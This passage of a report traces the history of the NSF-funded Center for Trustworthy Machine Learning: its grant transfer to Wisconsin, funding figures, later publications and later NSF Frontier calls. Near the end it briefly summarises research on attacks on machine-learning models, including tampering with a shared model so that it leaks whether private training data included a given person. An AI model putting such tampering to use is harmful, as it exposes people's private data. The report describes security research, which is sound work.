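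Jha and Chaudhuri had also worked together before the center existed. With Yizhen Wang, they had written a paper on the robustness of nearest-neighbor classifiers, published in 2018 before the grants began. The center may have helped them continue. McDaniel had expected contact between different fields to produce new ideas. The best evidence for that would be papers by members who had never worked together before 2018, but the poster features none.

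## The move to Wisconsin and the center's position since 2022

### What McDaniel took with him

McDaniel left Penn State in 2022 for the University of Wisconsin-Madison, where Jha already held one of the center's six original grants. UW–Madison's *Professor Patrick McDaniel Takes CDIS to New Heights* reported that he started that fall as a professor of computer science and brought research assistants from Penn State. One of them, Ryan Sheatsley, moved to Madison for the last year of his doctorate. He was the first author of the center's 2021 study of rules that limit an attacker.

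McDaniel's *Biography* lists the directorship of CTML as a current position and the directorship of Penn State's Institute for Networking and Security Research as one he held before the move. The institute was part of Penn State and stayed there. CTML was a project with a grant at each university, and its lead grant could move.

### How NSF moves a grant

NSF makes its grants to universities, so a researcher who changes jobs has no automatic right to take a grant along. NSF's *Request a Change to Your Award* lists four options. The old university can nominate a substitute PI, the grant can end, NSF can transfer the grant to the new university, or the old university can keep the grant and pay the new university through a subaward.

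Transferring a grant requires the agreement of NSF and both universities. UC Davis reproduces the procedure from NSF's policy guide. The researcher or the old university first notifies the NSF program officer. The old university then reports the progress made, the remaining work and its estimated total spending, including any bills still to come. The new university submits a budget for the remaining money and accepts responsibility for finishing the project on the original terms. If NSF approves, it deducts the agreed amount from the old grant and sets up a new grant with a new number at the new university. The two universities must settle any dispute over the amount themselves.

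Penn State could therefore have asked to keep the lead grant under another investigator. It had some reason to do so, since it had announced in 2018 that NSF had selected "Penn State to create, lead" the center. But it described the grant as McDaniel's in the same announcement, and he was the only Penn State investigator listed on the center's 2022 poster. A replacement would have taken over a project with one year left and five partners who had joined under a different director.

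Penn State and McDaniel each had a partial claim to the center. Penn State held the lead grant and had a say in where it went, while McDaniel's expertise was part of what NSF had chosen to fund. The other five universities held their own grants, which his departure did not affect. If Penn State had paid them through subawards instead, moving the lead grant to Wisconsin would have required new agreements with Stanford, UC San Diego, Virginia and Berkeley.

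After the move, Wisconsin had both McDaniel and Jha, each with a separate grant. The number of universities with an investigator in the center probably fell from six to five, unless Penn State appointed someone to replace McDaniel.

### The Wisconsin grant

HigherGov, a database of government grants and contracts, lists McDaniel's Wisconsin grant as award 2343611, for $3,366,846, with a start date of October 1, 2022. It has the same title and almost exactly the same abstract as the 2018 grants, and HigherGov links it to the 2017 call for proposals. That call had closed five years earlier, which suggests that the grant was a transfer rather than a new award. According to the entry, Wisconsin planned no subawards, so it did not expect to use this grant to pay Penn State or the other partners.

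HigherGov dates the award to October 2022, but NSF probably approved it later. NSF award numbers normally begin with the last two digits of the fiscal year in which the agency received the proposal. Penn State's number, 1805310, fits this pattern because the October 2017 window fell in fiscal 2018. Wisconsin's number begins with 23, and fiscal 2023 began on October 1, 2022, the grant's start date. The universities therefore probably filed the request on or after that day, and NSF probably set the start date to match McDaniel's first autumn in Madison.

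How much of the $3,366,846 was money from the original award is harder to establish. HigherGov gives only a total, and Penn State lists $4,971,520 for its own grant without indicating whether that is the amount before or after a transfer. If it is the amount before, the split between original and new money depends on how much Penn State kept. The table shows three possibilities.

| Amount Penn State kept | Left to transfer | New money in the Wisconsin grant |
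|---|---|---|
| $1,604,674 | $3,366,846 | None |
| $2,954,421, its likely first installment | $2,017,099 | $1,349,747 |
| $3,977,216, four fifths of its share | $994,304 | $2,372,542 |

If no new money was added, Penn State would have used less than a third of its share in the first four of the grant's five years. That would be slow spending, even for a center that had postponed its conference and may have lost events to the pandemic. The amount used would also be only a little over half of the $2,954,421 that Grantome lists for fiscal 2018.

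A large amount of new money is not easy to explain either. The founders had already asked for almost the maximum NSF allowed for a Frontier project, and NSF describes extra funding to complete a project's original work as rare.

The remaining possibility is that $4,971,520 is what Penn State had left after the transfer. If the Wisconsin money also came out of the original $9,979,647, the other five universities would then have shared only about $1.6 million, or roughly $330,000 each over five years. This is unlikely, because they had six of the project's seven investigators.

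Most or part of the Wisconsin grant was therefore probably money that NSF had already promised to Penn State. Adding the two universities' totals would count that money twice.

### When the grants ended

The Virginia and Berkeley grants were due to end on September 30, 2023, five years after they began. CPS-VO lists those dates but froze its archive on September 29, 2023, so it would not show any extension granted after that. The Stanford and UC San Diego grants and Jha's original grant at Wisconsin probably had the same planned end date, since NSF limited Frontier projects to five years. It is uncertain whether any of the five grants ran longer.

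Penn State marks its grant as finished and gives an end date of October 31, 2023. Grantome lists an end date one month earlier, which suggests a short extension. The grant stayed open for about a year after McDaniel left, perhaps so that Penn State could pay for work already under way.

McDaniel's grant at Wisconsin lasted much longer. Its first end date, September 30, 2024, was a year past the original five-year term, and HigherGov lists a later extension to September 30, 2026. A university can extend a grant without NSF approval only once, by up to 12 months, and only if money is left over. This extension was for 24 months, so NSF must have approved at least part of it. Such extensions ordinarily add time but no funds, so the later date is not evidence of new money.

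If the grant ended on that date, NSF funded the center for up to eight years instead of five. For the last three, however, Wisconsin may have been the only university with an active grant, which would have made the center much closer to a single research group than to the six-university project NSF funded in 2018.

HigherGov last changed its entry in April 2025, so the entry might not include a further extension. McDaniel has until January 28, 2027, 120 days after September 30, 2026, to file Wisconsin's final report. The lack of a closing statement in early December 2026 would therefore be weak evidence of whether the center had closed.

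### Whether the center is still active

McDaniel still wrote in *Areas of Expertise and Qualifications and Leadership* on December 1, 2026, that he "serves as Director" of the center. UW–Madison's *Patrick McDaniel*, a profile for journalists, also gives him that title and describes CTML as a $10 million project. These pages are weak evidence that the center still has money or that its members still work together, because a director can keep a title after a grant ends and the $10 million is the size of the 2018 award.

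By then McDaniel had also become the first associate dean for research in Wisconsin's College of Computing and Artificial Intelligence. The center's *Outreach & Education* page, at a Penn State web address, did not reflect the move and still advertised the 2021 camp.

Publications are better evidence of activity after the move. NSF's public repository has nine records for the Wisconsin grant, two of them for the same paper. Researchers often credit a grant that paid for only part of their work, so the eight papers don't measure how much research the grant funded. Their subjects show how the research had broadened.

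Three of the eight deal with privacy, which was not one of the center's three original directions. They cover how an attacker can learn about a model's training data from the model. In one, the attacker tampers with a general-purpose model and supplies it to a victim, who adapts it with private data. The tampering lets the attacker later find out whether, for example, that data included pictures of a particular person.

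Another paper is a study of how people use an AI assistant to write code for security-related tasks. Participants with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without it and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The study measured human behavior directly, although the center had no social scientists.

Research on adversarial examples also continued. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, presented at the 32nd USENIX Security Symposium, breaks known attacks into their components and recombines them into 576 attacks, 568 of them previously unexplored. The researchers compared the attacks on seven datasets with a theoretical attack that sets an upper limit on performance. An attack's performance depended heavily on the type of data, whether the model had defenses, and what the attacker could change and compute. A defense that stops the few attacks researchers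 usually test may therefore fail against others.

### Later Frontier projects

After CTML's award, NSF moved Frontier projects from the main SaTC solicitation into separate calls. NSF's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace Frontiers (SaTC Frontiers)*, the 2019 call, kept the project size at $5 million to $10 million over up to five years and offered $15 million for about two awards. It also kept the collaboration plan, the paid coordinator and the plan for broadening participation. Applicants now had to send a letter of intent almost three months before the deadline, and each researcher could join only one proposal. HigherGov's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace Frontiers* lists the same budget and project size for the next call, which closed in November 2021.

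NSF later announced $25.4 million for "ambitious research and center-scale projects" and described three of them. The announcement refers to SaTC's tenth year, so it probably dates from 2022, and the projects probably came from the 2021 call. The table compares the three projects with CTML.

| Year | Lead university | Subject | Universities | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Penn State | Security of machine learning (CTML) | 6 | $9,979,647 |
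| About 2022 | North Carolina State | Security of open-source software | 4 | Part of $25.4 million |
| About 2022 | Florida | Security and privacy for marginalized and vulnerable people | 3 | Part of $25.4 million |
| About 2022 | Indiana | Secure computing on shared systems such as the cloud | 8 | Part of $25.4 million |

NSF did not announce separate amounts for the three projects. If they received the whole $25.4 million, the average was about $8.5 million, somewhat less than CTML's total. None could have received more than $10 million, so each would have received at least $5.4 million. CTML's total was at the top of the range, but three of the earlier Frontier projects had also received about $10 million.

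The Indiana project was a broader partnership than CTML, with eight universities. One was Penn State, which therefore remained part of a Frontier project after it lost the lead of CTML. The Florida project was smaller but combined computer scientists with social scientists. The North Carolina State team planned to work with industry and government agencies to protect software already in use, whereas CTML's founders had stressed defenses for systems not yet widely used.

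CTML differed most clearly in its subject, the security of machine learning, which was not the focus of any of the three later projects or the seven from 2012 to 2014. The Indiana project comes closest, because one of its aims is to let people train models on private data without exposing the data. It relies on protected areas of computer chips, which can keep malicious software from reading the data but do not stop a trained model from misclassifying an adversarial example. The comparison omits awards from the 2019 call, so CTML may not have been the only Frontier project on its subject.

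### The current call

A group with CTML's plans could not get as large a grant from NSF's main security program today. NSF's *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, solicitation NSF 25-515, limits research projects to $1.2 million over up to four years. CTML's award was more than eight times that. NSF expects to make about 75 awards from $60 million a year, so one award of CTML's size would take a sixth of a year's budget. The limit still applied in October 2026, when the government last updated its grants listing, *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (NSF SaTC)* (2024). The listing gives a closing date of January 25, 2027.

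NSF may still be willing to fund centers. The preceding SaTC solicitation also had only Small and Medium projects, because Frontier projects had their own calls. NSF could issue another such call without changing the main program.

The 2017 solicitation did not list machine learning among its topics, but cybersecurity and artificial intelligence is now one of the program's five broad topics. McDaniel was the lead author of a 2023 vision statement for security research that, according to NSF, helped inform the new program, along with several government strategies. NSF has also extended some of the Frontier rules to much smaller teams, so any research project with a budget above $600,000 now needs a collaboration plan and a plan for broadening participation.
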